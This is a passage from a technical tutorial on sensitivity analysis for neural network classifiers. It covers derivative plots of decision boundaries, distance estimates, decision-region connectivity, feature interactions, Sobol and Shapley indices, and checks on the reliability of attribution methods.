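A peak can appear away from a class boundary if the score changes unevenly. For example, if the approval probability jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 over a short range of income, the dots there are high even though the network approves applicants on both sides of the jump. Engelbrecht argued only that a larger derivative makes a change of class more likely. To confirm a boundary, the analyst can check whether the patterns that produced the high dots have outputs near 0.5.

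Unlike Goh's differences, the derivatives are exact and require no step size. The method also never creates an unrealistic applicant, but it covers only values that occur in the data. Suppose the output is sigmoid(40·(income − 0.5)) and no applicant has an income between 0.4 and 0.6. The derivative at the boundary is 10, but the highest dot on the plot is only 0.7. Goh's sweep would vary each applicant's income through the gap and show the full peak. But with no data in the gap, the exact position of that peak would depend partly on chance in training.

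### Tests on known boundaries

Engelbrecht first tested the method on two features, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Patterns within 0.5 of the origin belonged to one class and all others to a second. The network had three hidden units and trained on 250 random patterns. After 50 passes through the data, the plot for x2 had peaks near −0.4 and 0.4, but the plot for x1 had none. After 500 passes, x1 had peaks near −0.45 and 0.48, and the results for x2 were similar.

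The thesis calls these axis-parallel boundaries, with true positions at −0.5 and 0.5. But the circle passes through every value of x1 between those two, so by the thesis's own definition it is not axis-parallel. The peaks appear because the height of a dot depends on the direction of the boundary:

```
height at the boundary = steepness of the output across the boundary
                         × |cosine of the angle between the feature's axis
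                            and the perpendicular to the boundary|
```

On this circle, the cosine is x1 divided by 0.5. At the far left and right, a change in x1 moves straight across the boundary, and the dots reach their full height. Where x1 is 0.25, the dots reach half that height. At the top and bottom of the circle, a change in x1 moves along the boundary and has almost no effect.

Treating the four peaks as thresholds would give a square boundary instead of a circle and misclassify the patterns in the corners, about 5 percent of the total. The lower dots between the peaks show that the boundary isn't square, because a square would produce none. However, only about 20 of the 250 random patterns lie within 0.05 of the circle, and about six of those are far enough left or right to form the peaks for x1. This may be why the peaks were slightly out of place.

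The second test used a rule with straight boundaries. A pattern belonged to class 1 if x1 was at least 0.7, or if x1 was at most 0.3 and x2 was greater than −0.2 − x1. With 400 training patterns and four hidden units, the plot for x1 had clear peaks near 0.3 and 0.7. The slanted part of the boundary produced a plateau about 7 high, from −0.8 to 0.3 for x1 and from −0.35 to 0.65 for x2. Both plateaus were too short, since the true ranges are −1 to 0.3 and −0.5 to 0.8.

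Unlike the low plateaus in Goh's averaged curves, where only a few patterns cross the boundary at each step, this plateau shows each pattern as a separate dot. The boundary slants at 45 degrees, so dots for patterns on it should reach 71 percent of the height of a peak if the output is equally steep everywhere. Many dots below the plateau lie near zero because most patterns with the same x1 are far from the boundary.

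For the third test, Engelbrecht drew 600 patterns in four classes, whose averages differed on the first feature but not on the second. The plots showed three boundaries for the first feature and none for the second. Each output had one peak for each neighbouring class, so the two outer classes had one peak each and the two inner classes had two. This was an easy case because the features had a correlation of only 0.1 within each class. With strongly correlated features, a missing peak would be weaker evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

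The last test used the iris data, with 100 flowers for training and 50 for testing. The output for versicolor had boundaries in petal length and petal width but none in the sepal measurements. Using these boundaries as thresholds in a rule-extraction program made its rules 2 percent more accurate on test data and improved its least accurate rule by 4 percent. If the program used the same 50 test flowers, 2 percent is a single flower. Engelbrecht had stopped training when the network classified every test flower correctly, so the test flowers were not fully independent of the network.

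### Which hidden unit forms which boundary

The same plot works for a hidden unit. Engelbrecht plots the derivative of the unit's own value with respect to each feature, so the dots are highest where the unit is halfway between off and on. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993), in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*, had already used sensitivities to study hidden units.

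In the network for the straight-sided rule, the first hidden unit had a plateau about 6 high that matched the slanted boundary. The second unit had a peak at 0.7, and the fourth had one at 0.3. The third unit's derivatives were close to zero at every pattern, so it formed no boundary, and Engelbrecht concluded it could be removed. In the four-class network, each of the three hidden units formed one boundary.

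A unit with no peaks may still output a nonzero constant, such as 1. Deleting it would shift every score it feeds into, unless the analyst adds its contribution to the next layer's biases.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a high dot shows that a unit is switching but not that the output depends on it. In the straight-sided rule, the line x1 + x2 = −0.2 continues beyond the slanted boundary. Where x1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, both sides of the line belong to class 0, so the first unit can switch there without changing the class. Multiplying the unit's derivative by its weight to the score and by o(1 − o) gives its actual effect on the output.

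The one-to-one match between hidden units and boundaries also depends on the problem. A network needs several hidden units to form a single circular boundary, and each contributes only a section.

### From steepness to distance

Engelbrecht used the size of the derivative to measure how close a pattern is to a boundary, and sped up training by using only the patterns closest to the boundaries by this measure. The derivative gives a rough ranking within one network, but it is not a distance. At an income of 0.6, the outputs sigmoid(40·(income − 0.5)) and sigmoid(10·(income − 0.5)) have derivatives of 0.7 and 2.0, although both boundaries are 0.1 away.

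Dividing the score by its slope removes this dependence on steepness. For a linear score that is zero at the boundary, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the exact shortest distance:

**distance = |score| / length of the score's gradient**

With several classes, the score in this formula is the difference between two class scores, and the smallest resulting distance identifies the nearest boundary. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses the same estimate to identify when storing a network's weights less precisely could move a boundary past a pattern.

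The result depends on which output the analyst uses. The income-and-savings classifier has a linear score, so the formula gives its true distances. Using the probability minus 0.5 instead, which is also zero at the boundary, gives different answers:

| Applicant (income, savings) | Length of the probability's gradient | Distance from the score | Distance from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.07 | 0.089 | 0.092 |
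| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 2.24 |

The error grows with distance because the probability saturates far from the boundary. In *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, Yueksel (2026) proves more generally that rescaling a score can change the estimated distance without moving the boundary.

Yueksel also tested whether moving a rejected person along the gradient by the estimated distance would reverse the decision. With ordinary networks, the move reached the boundary for every rejected person in German credit data, but for only 74 percent in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The difference comes mainly from curvature, since the step overshoots the boundary if the score's rise speeds up along the path and falls short if it slows down.

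Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured how large such errors can be in a 12-layer network that distinguishes ships from planes. They used an optimisation program to search for the boundary point closest to each image. The formula's estimate was about half the true distance for images very close to the boundary, and as little as a twentieth of it for others. When they followed the gradient direction until the class changed, the distance averaged 1.06 times the shortest one. For 7 percent of the images, however, the path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

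So the gradient predicted the direction to the boundary much better than the distance. Searching along the gradient takes little computation. Once the analyst has found a point across the boundary, halving the interval ten times locates a crossing to within a thousandth of the interval's original length. Yueksel likewise recommends such a search wherever it is computationally feasible.

### What carries over to large networks

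Sharp outputs make Engelbrecht's plots harder to read. At half its height, a peak is 0.35 wide with a steepness of 10 but only 0.09 wide with a steepness of 40, so fewer patterns fall inside it. Saturation can then remove the remaining signal. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko report in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) that as training continued well past the best test result, more and more points away from the boundary had tiny gradients of the training error, and the computer returned exactly zero for many of them. Class scores avoid the saturation of the final output, but their derivatives do not peak at the boundary, so they suit the distance formula rather than this plot.

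Networks with ReLU hidden units still produce peaks if the output is a probability. Their hidden-unit plots look different, because a ReLU's slope is either zero or a constant. In the first hidden layer, a unit's boundary therefore appears as a step between these two levels instead of a peak. The distance formula is exact for a ReLU network if the path to the nearest boundary stays within one linear region. These regions can be tiny, so the formula may be exact only for inputs already close to a boundary.

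A large number of features is a more serious obstacle. In an image, a boundary that depends on many pixels produces no clear peak for any single pixel. Researchers who study image classifiers therefore measure distances along directions that change many pixels together.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, located class boundaries around 100 correctly classified test images. For each image, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each added direction. In an ordinarily trained network, the change needed to reach the boundary was still hard to see in the fiftieth direction. One nearest point, or one gradient, therefore describes only a small part of the boundary around an image.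 Training on deliberately misleading images moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, and the training method mattered more than the network's architecture.

For some networks, the gap between the two highest class scores indicates how close an input is to a class boundary and takes even less computation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) compared this gap with estimated distances to the boundary in networks trained to resist misleading changes to their inputs. The correlation was as high as 0.86 but weak in two of the networks, so an analyst should check it on a sample of images before relying on the gap.

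### Examining the decision regions directly

None of these measurements shows how the boundaries fit together. In the straight-sided test, the peaks at 0.3 and 0.7 do not show that class 1 occupies two separate areas with class 0 between them. Melnik and Pollack's (1999) algorithm extracts the regions themselves. It treats each hidden unit as an on/off switch, finds where the units' switching lines intersect, and keeps the pieces where the output changes. The result is exact for networks of such switches and approximate for sigmoid networks.

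The algorithm was tested on an 80-unit network that had learned to recognise points inside a circle of radius 1. It found the expected region, but also others at a distance of 50 or more, far from the data. A plot of derivatives at the training patterns could not have shown those distant regions. They would matter only if the network received inputs that far from the data.

Another of their networks predicted the monthly direction of the S&P 500 stock index from three inputs and was right on more than 80 percent of its data. The part of the input space containing the training data had 28 decision regions, most of them very small. Melnik and Pollack inferred that the network had enclosed scattered examples instead of learning a general pattern. Derivative plots would probably have shown many points with large derivatives, but not that those points surrounded small regions.

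The computation the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of features. *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis* (Melnik, 2002) introduced a method that avoids this growth and works for any classifier with decision regions. It runs the classifier at points along the straight line between two patterns in the same class and links them if the class never changes. In the straight-sided test, class 1 would split into two groups with no links between them, because every line from one to the other crosses class 0.

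A class of 1,000 patterns has 499,500 lines, one for each pair, however many features the patterns have. Testing 20 points per line takes about 10 million runs of the network, and testing only a sample of the lines would reduce that number. The links show how a class is divided but not which features divide it, so the method complements derivative plots. The lines may also pass through unrealistic inputs, such as a blend of two photographs.

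Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran the same kind of check on their ship classifier. Of the lines between correctly classified ships, 89 percent stayed within the class, and they could connect every pair through other ships. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the idea from lines to surfaces to look for holes in a class's region. They joined four images of one class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface of images from the same class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tested in six large image classifiers, to within half a grey level per pixel. They point out that this test doesn't measure how close the boundary lies to an image. A region can be large and free of holes and still have a boundary within a tiny change of every photograph in it.

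## Features that act together

Plots of one feature at a time can show where each feature matters, but a classifier may respond to a combination of features. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a missed payment might count heavily against an applicant with large debts but make no difference to one without debt.

Changing one feature at a time can miss or misread an interaction, as two small rules show. AND outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

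| First input | Second input | AND | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both inputs to an AND function are off, switching on either one leaves the output at 0. An analyst who measured sensitivity only at that point, as in Saito and Nakano's first measure, would conclude that neither input matters. If both inputs are on, switching off either one changes the output, so each input seems to control it alone.

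When a classifier computes the parity of two inputs, changing either one flips the output. Switching on the first input raises the output by 1 if the second is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on. If these cases are equally common, the signed average change is zero. The average absolute change is 1, but it would also be 1 for a rule that copied the first input and ignored the second, so neither average reveals the interaction.

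### Second differences

To detect an interaction between two features, we can compare the effect of changing both with the effects of changing each alone:

```
second difference = f(both changed) − f(first changed) − f(second changed) + f(neither changed)
```

This is how much the second change alters the effect of the first. Starting from both inputs off:

| Rule | Calculation | Second difference |
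|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −2 |

The second difference depends on whether we measure the classifier's score or its probability. The income-and-savings classifier has the score 4·income + 2·savings − 3, whose second difference is zero everywhere. For the probability, raising both features from 0 to 0.5 gives a second difference of 0.500 − 0.269 − 0.119 + 0.047 = 0.159, and raising both from 0.5 to 1 gives −0.159. This interaction arises only because the sigmoid that converts the score into a probability is nonlinear.

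A network can compute AND from a score with no interaction between the inputs, such as 20·x1 + 20·x2 − 30, which is positive only when both inputs are 1. Parity requires an interaction, because its score must be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without an interaction, the first two scores would have the same sum as the last two, but the first sum must be negative and the second positive.

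For continuous features, the size of the steps matters too. In the income-and-debt network, only the second hidden unit receives both features, so it is the only source of interaction in the score. Raising both features from 0.5 to 1 gives a second difference of 0.32. As the steps shrink toward zero, the second difference divided by the product of the two steps approaches the mixed second derivative. This derivative is zero at (0.5, 0.5) because the hidden unit is at the midpoint of its sigmoid, where the curvature is zero.

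In a ReLU network, the score is linear within each region of the input space, so its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists. Only steps that cross into another region can reveal an interaction.

### The number of combinations

A network with d features has d(d − 1)/2 pairs. The number of larger groups grows much faster:

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
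| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 |
| 23 | 253 | 1,771 | 8,388,584 |
| 3,072 | 4.7 million | 4.8 billion | About 10^925 |

Checking every pair is feasible for a credit-card data set with 23 features, but it can miss larger combinations. If a rule requires three inputs to be on and all three start off, changing one or two of them has no effect. With three-input parity, the second difference for the first two inputs is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on, so the average is zero. The corresponding difference for k features requires 2^k runs at each pattern.

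Saito and Nakano limited their search for if-then rules to medically meaningful combinations of symptoms and changed the symptoms in turn. Corbett-Clark notes that the search would not find every rule because its depth was limited.

### Splitting the output's variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure interactions without testing every group separately. They divide the variance of the output among the features and their combinations. The method assumes that the features vary independently. For two features, the output splits into four parts:

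```
f0          = average of f
f1(x1)      = average of f when x1 is known − f0
f2(x2)      = average of f when x2 is known − f0
f12(x1, x2) = f − f0 − f1 − f2
```

The part f12 contains whatever the separate effects cannot explain. Each part except f0 averages to zero over any one of its features. With independent features, this makes the product of any two different parts average to zero, so their variances add up:

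**V = V1 + V2 + V12**

With more features, the sum has a term for every group. The two most useful indices for feature i are:

```
first-order index = V_i / V
                  = variance of (average of f when feature i is known) / V

total index       = (sum of the variances of all groups that include i) / V
                  = average of (variance of f when all features except i are known) / V
```

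A feature's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that we expect to remove by learning the feature's value. Its total index is the share that we expect to remain if we know every other feature.

Suppose the two inputs to parity are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 half the time, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning the first input leaves the average output at 0.5, so V1 is zero, and V2 is zero for the same reason. V12 therefore accounts for all of the variance. Each input has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

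For AND with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.25 and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The average output is 0 when the first input is 0, and 0.5 when it is 1. These two averages have a variance of 0.0625, a third of the total. The second input and the interaction also account for a third each, so each input has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3.

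These values depend on the population as well as the rule. If each parity input is 1 for 90 percent of cases, its first-order index rises from 0 to 0.39. When one input is 0, we can now usually predict the output, because the other input is probably 1.

With independent features, V_i is also the variance of the feature's partial dependence curve. This explains the flat curve in the example from Goldstein and colleagues, where X2 had a slope of +5 or −5 depending on X3. With the random noise left out of their formula, X2 has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.998. An analyst deciding which features to drop should therefore look at the total index.

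The sum of all the total indices is the mean dimension, which describes how many features typically act together. It is 1 if there are no interactions, 4/3 for AND and 2 for parity. *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models* (Hahn, 2022) develops a way to estimate the mean dimension from data and uses this method to compare image networks and to study where in a network interactions occur.

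### Estimating the indices

An analyst can estimate both indices for all d features by mixing two sets of random patterns:

1. Draw two independent tables, A and B, with N patterns each.
2. For each feature i, copy A and replace the column for feature i with the column from B. Call this mixed table A_i.
3. Run the network on A, B and the d mixed tables.
4. Compute V from the outputs for A and B, then apply these formulas to each feature:

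```
first-order index ≈ average of [ f(B) × ( f(A_i) − f(A) ) ] / V
total index       ≈ average of [ ( f(A) − f(A_i) )² ] / (2V)
```

This takes N(d + 2) runs. The first formula works because matching rows of B and A_i share only feature i, so any relationship between their outputs must come from that feature. In the second formula, matching rows of A and A_i differ only in feature i, so their differences measure the variation that the other features don't explain. For two-input parity, the replacement value differs from the original half the time, which flips the output. The average squared difference is therefore 0.5, and dividing by 2 × 0.25 gives 1.

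The total index uses only changes to one feature at a time. It still detects the interaction in parity because the changes start from many different patterns, and squaring the resulting output changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling. A total index well above the first-order index shows that a feature interacts with others but doesn't identify them. Identifying them requires indices for pairs of features, and the usual design for estimating these along with the first-order and total indices takes N(2d + 2) runs.

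### Dropping inputs from small classifiers

Miao and Matveev applied Sobol indices to a network that diagnoses diabetes from eight inputs, including glucose, body mass index (BMI), age and number of pregnancies. The network had ten hidden units and was trained on data from 500 patients. They tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536, and the indices gradually stabilized as the sample size increased. Glucose, BMI and age had the largest first-order indices.

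They then retrained the network on subsets of the inputs, with these results on 200 test patients:

| Inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 82.5% |
| Glucose, BMI, age and insulin | About 80% |
| Pregnancies, blood pressure, skin thickness and family history | About 69% |

Dropping the four less influential inputs lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, or five test patients. The network trained on only those four did little better than always predicting no diabetes, which would be correct for about 65 percent of the patients in the full data set. The ranking therefore separated the more useful inputs from the less useful ones. However, sampling each input independently can create unrealistic patients, such as a 21-year-old with twelve pregnancies.

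Miao and Matveev considered the method practically impossible for the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which had 3,072 inputs instead of eight. With N = 65,536, the number of runs, N(d + 2), rises from 655,360 to 201 million. As partial solutions, they suggested parallel computing or approximating the network with a simpler mathematical form.

A computer that processes 10,000 small images per second would finish the runs in under six hours, so the number of runs alone may not make the method impractical. But if each pixel is drawn independently, the indices would describe how the network responds to coloured static rather than to photographs.

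An earlier study estimated total indices with a different method, the extended Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (eFAST). eFAST makes the features oscillate across a sequence of patterns, the feature of interest much faster than the others. Fourier analysis then separates the output's variation by frequency. Variation at the fast feature's frequency and its multiples gives the first-order index. Variation at the low frequencies comes from the other features alone, so subtracting it from the whole gives the total index.

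Sadeghyan (2018), in *A new robust feature selection method using variance-based sensitivity analysis*, summed each feature's total indices over all the output classes and removed the features with the smallest sums:

| Data set | Features before and after | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 → 2 | 78.65% → 78.12% |
| Yeast | 8 → 6 | 59.29% → 59.56% |
| Letters | 16 → 11 | 85.38% → 85.82% |
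| Waveforms | 21 → 11 | 85.04% → 85.44% |
| Mushrooms | 21 → 7 | 100% → 100% |

On the diabetes data, the difference is one patient out of 192. Sadeghyan also added the waveform features one at a time, training a new network after each addition. Accuracy rose much faster when the highest-ranked features were added first than when the lowest-ranked were, which supports the ranking.

The formula for the total index in Sadeghyan's paper holds the feature of interest fixed instead of the other features. Taken literally, it would give an irrelevant feature the maximum value of 1. The results suggest that the program used the correct definition, but anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check the formula.

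### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the parts of the output are no longer uncorrelated and their variances no longer add up to V. Consider a score x1 + x2, where both features follow bell curves with a variance of 1:

| Correlation | First-order index, each | Total index, each | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the first-order indices add up to 1.8, or 180% of the output variance. Learning x1 also reveals a lot about x2, so both indices include much of the same variation. The total index for x1 is low because little uncertainty about x1 remains once we know x2. The gap between a feature's first-order and total indices therefore no longer measures interaction.

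The sampling procedure also fails, because replacing one column breaks the relationship between the features. In this example, the formula for the total index would return 0.28 instead of 0.1.

*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) describes two alternatives. The first splits each feature's contribution into a part due to the feature itself and a part due to its correlation with other features, though this is difficult in practice. The second uses Shapley values, from game theory. For each possible order of the features, we add them one at a time and record how much more of the variance each one explains. We then average each feature's results over all the orders. These shares always add up to the whole variance. With d features there are d! orders, so in practice the analyst samples some of them.

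Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the network does not use. If the score is x1 alone and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, x2 still receives 32 percent of the credit. Shapley values also do not show how much of a feature's credit comes from its interaction with other features.

### Whole-image changes

Kharyuk and colleagues made variance-based analysis practical for image networks by using a few image transformations as the inputs to analyse, instead of thousands of pixels. One set altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, flipped or rotated the image, and blurred part of it. Another set included erasing a rectangle and converting the image to grey. They applied these transformations to photographs and measured the variance of the hidden units and outputs in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18.

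This approach also avoids the problem of correlated pixels, because the analyst chooses the strength of each change independently. Another version of the experiment switched each change on or off at random to keep images from accumulating too many alterations. The settings then depended on the switches, so this version used Shapley values instead of Sobol indices.

They also treated the order of the changes as a variable. Its first-order index was low but its total index was high, so the order mattered mainly in combination with other variables. This makes sense because rotating a photograph and then erasing a rectangle gives a different image from erasing first and then rotating.

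Hidden units can respond strongly to a change in the input without the predicted class changing. Flipping images horizontally produced clear patterns of sensitivity inside the networks but lowered AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3 to 56.2 percent, while changing the hue lowered it to 33.9 percent. The sensitivity indices also depend on the range of each change, so allowing larger rotations would usually make rotation seem more important.

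### Seeing interactions in a plot

Plate, Bert and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, introduced a plot that shows a feature's effects and signs of its interactions together. They demonstrated it on a network that modelled how smoking and drinking affect the risk of lung cancer. R Documentation's *GAM-style effects plots for interpreting MLP and MONMLP models* explains how to draw it for one feature:

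1. Choose a baseline value for the feature, such as its mean.
2. For each pattern, subtract the output with the feature at its baseline from the output with the feature at its actual value. The other features keep their values.
3. Plot this effect as a short line segment above the feature's actual value.
4. Give the segment a slope equal to the partial derivative at that pattern.

If the feature has no interactions, the segments form a single line or curve. If it does, segments at the same horizontal position appear at different heights. The R page includes an example with six features between 0 and 1:

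5·sin(10·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² − 10·x4 + 20·x5·x6

With baselines of 0.5 and a network that has learned the formula well, the plot for x4 is a straight line from +5 to −5, and the plot for x3 is a U-shaped curve. The effect of x5 is 20·x6·(x5 − 0.5), so its segments spread out vertically on both sides of the baseline. At x5 = 1, they lie anywhere between 0 and 10, depending on x6. At the baseline, every effect is zero, but the slopes still range from 0 to 20, which shows the interaction.

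The plot does not show which features interact with each other. Here x1, x2, x5 and x6 all have vertical spread, but a reader cannot tell from it that x5 interacts with x6 and not with x1. Colouring the segments by the value of a second feature can help, and so can dividing the data into subsets, as Goh did.

Goldstein and colleagues use a similar idea when they centre their individual curves, shifting each one to start at zero. The shifted curves coincide if the feature has no interactions with other features, and otherwise they spread apart. In their Boston housing example, interactions with the age of homes created differences of up to about 14 percent of the range of house prices.

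They also fitted a model with an unnecessary interaction term to data generated from X1² + X2 plus noise. The individual curves for X1 were almost parallel, which showed that the model had correctly learned very little interaction.

An interaction can exist even if the analysis doesn't find it, because the network may have been unable to learn it. Plate, Bert and colleagues examined this possibility in *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, using data on smoking, drinking and 28 types of cancer. Their best group of networks reduced the prediction error by 8.3 percent compared with predicting only how common each cancer was. A simple model that used age and years of cigarette smoking reduced it by 7.1 percent, so there seemed to be few complex relationships to learn.

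To check that the networks could have found such relationships, they invented cancers with known causes, including one whose risk depended on years of beer drinking multiplied by years of cigar smoking. This interaction affected only 482 of the 9,562 people with complete records. The networks predicted the invented cancers about as well as a model that already included the correct interaction, and considerably better than simpler models. The real data therefore probably contained no interactions as strong as the invented ones. Ordinary networks, which lacked these networks' safeguards against memorising the training data, predicted the real cancers worse than the overall rates did. Many of the interactions in a plot of an ordinary network could be accidents of training.

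## Testing whether the result can be trusted

A sensitivity analysis produces a ranking of features even when the step is too small or the code contains a mistake. The analyst usually can't compare this ranking with a correct one, because which features matter to the network is not known beforehand. The analyst therefore tests the result indirectly, by changing something that should affect it or something that should not, and checking whether it changes as expected.

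| Check | Expected result | Fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the step, sample and baseline | The ranking hardly changes | The result depends on an arbitrary setting |
| Add a feature that cannot matter | It ranks near the bottom | Noise looks like an effect |
| Plant a feature that must matter | It ranks at the top | The method misses or misplaces real effects |
| Retrain from other starting weights | The rankings agree | The result describes one network, not the data |
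| Randomise the weights | The result changes completely | The result does not depend on what the network learned |
| Remove the top-ranked features | Accuracy falls faster than after random removal | The ranking does not pick out the useful features |

The first check takes minutes, but the last can require training hundreds of new networks, so it is mainly useful to researchers comparing methods.

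### Settings that should not matter

If halving or doubling the step makes the sensitivities jump irregularly, rounding errors probably dominate. If the sensitivities change steadily, the output curves over the length of the step. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) moved single features by between 1 and 50 percent of their range and got similar results throughout, but with smaller moves, rounding left the output exactly the same. Resampling the patterns with the bootstrap tests how much the sensitivities depend on the sample.

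The baseline needs care because what it represents can change without anyone noticing. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two handwritten-digit networks that gave the same output for every image, although one received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps, because zero meant black for one network and white for the other.

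In the income-and-savings classifier, shifting the feature scales can reverse the sign of a contribution measured from an all-zero baseline. Subtracting 1 from both features and changing the score to 4·income + 2·savings + 3 leaves every applicant's probability unchanged. But the all-zero baseline, which used to represent someone with no income or savings, now represents someone at the top of both scales. For the applicant in the middle of both scales, income's contribution therefore changes from +0.302 to −0.302. Describing the baseline as a person or an image instead of as "zero" avoids confusing these two baselines.

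### A feature that cannot matter

To find out how large a sensitivity can arise by chance, the analyst can add a useless feature and retrain the network. A shuffled copy of a real feature works well because it has the same spread of values but no connection with the class. Any real feature that ranks below the shuffled copy has no demonstrated effect.

One copy is a weak test, since an irrelevant feature would beat it half the time. With 20 copies, an irrelevant feature with the same distribution has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 percent, of beating them all. In a data set with 23 features, all irrelevant, about one would still pass on average.

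If a feature scores higher than the shuffled copies, this shows that the network uses it, but not that the feature was needed. Unlike a shuffled copy, which is unrelated to every other feature, a real but irrelevant feature may be correlated with a useful one, and the network may then give it some weight.

### A feature that must matter

One way to check a sensitivity method is to build data in which the features that determine the class are known. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) did this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* with images made of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other contained the same meaningless pattern of lines in every image. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

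The trained networks classified 99.99 percent of test images correctly, and blanking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients were large in both blocks. Shah and colleagues then trained new networks on images that all had the digit at the top, and the gradients of these networks highlighted only the top block. They concluded that gradients can "leak", highlighting parts of an image where the evidence appears in other images.

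In a smaller version of the problem, each pattern has ten features. One of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the sign of the nonzero feature determines the class. A score equal to the sum of the first five features classifies every pattern correctly. Its gradient is always 1 for each of those five features and 0 for the rest, so it doesn't show which one determined the class. If the third feature is +1, setting it to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while setting the other four to 0 changes nothing because they are already 0. Shah and colleagues found the same equal gradients in a network with 10,000 hidden units trained on data of this kind, and proved that they can occur in an idealised, infinitely wide network.

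The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, since a small change in any of the five features would change the score. But it does not show which features provide the evidence in this particular pattern, and removing features measures that better. By contrast, the gradients of networks trained to resist misleading changes highlighted only the block with the digit.

Planted features can also show how results depend on which output is explained. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a chosen class. The quality of gradient maps varied considerably depending on whether they explained class scores or probabilities, and the maps for scores located the relevant region better.

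### Retraining from other starting weights

The next step is to train perhaps ten networks on the same data from different starting weights and compare how they rank the input features. A common measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

If the networks predict equally well but rank the features differently, the features may be substitutes for each other. An earlier section gave four credit scores that agree on every applicant whose income equals their savings. Their sensitivities are:

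| Score | Income | Savings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4·income + 2·savings − 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6·income − 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6·savings − 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10·income − 4·savings − 3 | 10 | −4 | 6 |

The effect of each feature differs between networks, and savings even help in some and hurt in others, but the effect of raising both features together is the same in every network. The retraining check therefore shows which statements the data support. An analyst studying lending in general should report only the last column.

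A refused applicant's case is different because the lender used one particular network. That network's sensitivities correctly describe how it would respond, even if other networks would have responded differently. But if retraining would have reversed the advice about savings, the lender has reason to doubt whether the network should make the decision.

Hahn compared networks trained in the standard way with networks trained by a variant designed to find weights that can shift a little without raising the error much. The comparison used the mean dimension and another importance measure. Such comparisons matter because changing the training procedure can alter what a network relies on even if its accuracy stays about the same.

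### Gradients that differ while the predictions agree

Two networks can even give identical probabilities for every possible input and still have different class-score gradients, as in the earlier example of adding 10 × income to every loan score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that any function g of the input would do. With g added to every class score, the probability of class i becomes

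```
exp(s_i + g) / sum over m of exp(s_m + g)
   = exp(g)·exp(s_i) / ( exp(g) × sum over m of exp(s_m) )
   = exp(s_i) / sum over m of exp(s_m)
```

which is the original probability. But the gradient of the score is now the gradient of s_i plus the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, a suitable choice can make the gradient map for a given image look like anything at all.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on the photograph classifier VGG19. After the alteration, maps computed from the class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the photograph's class, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also produce such a pair of networks by accident.

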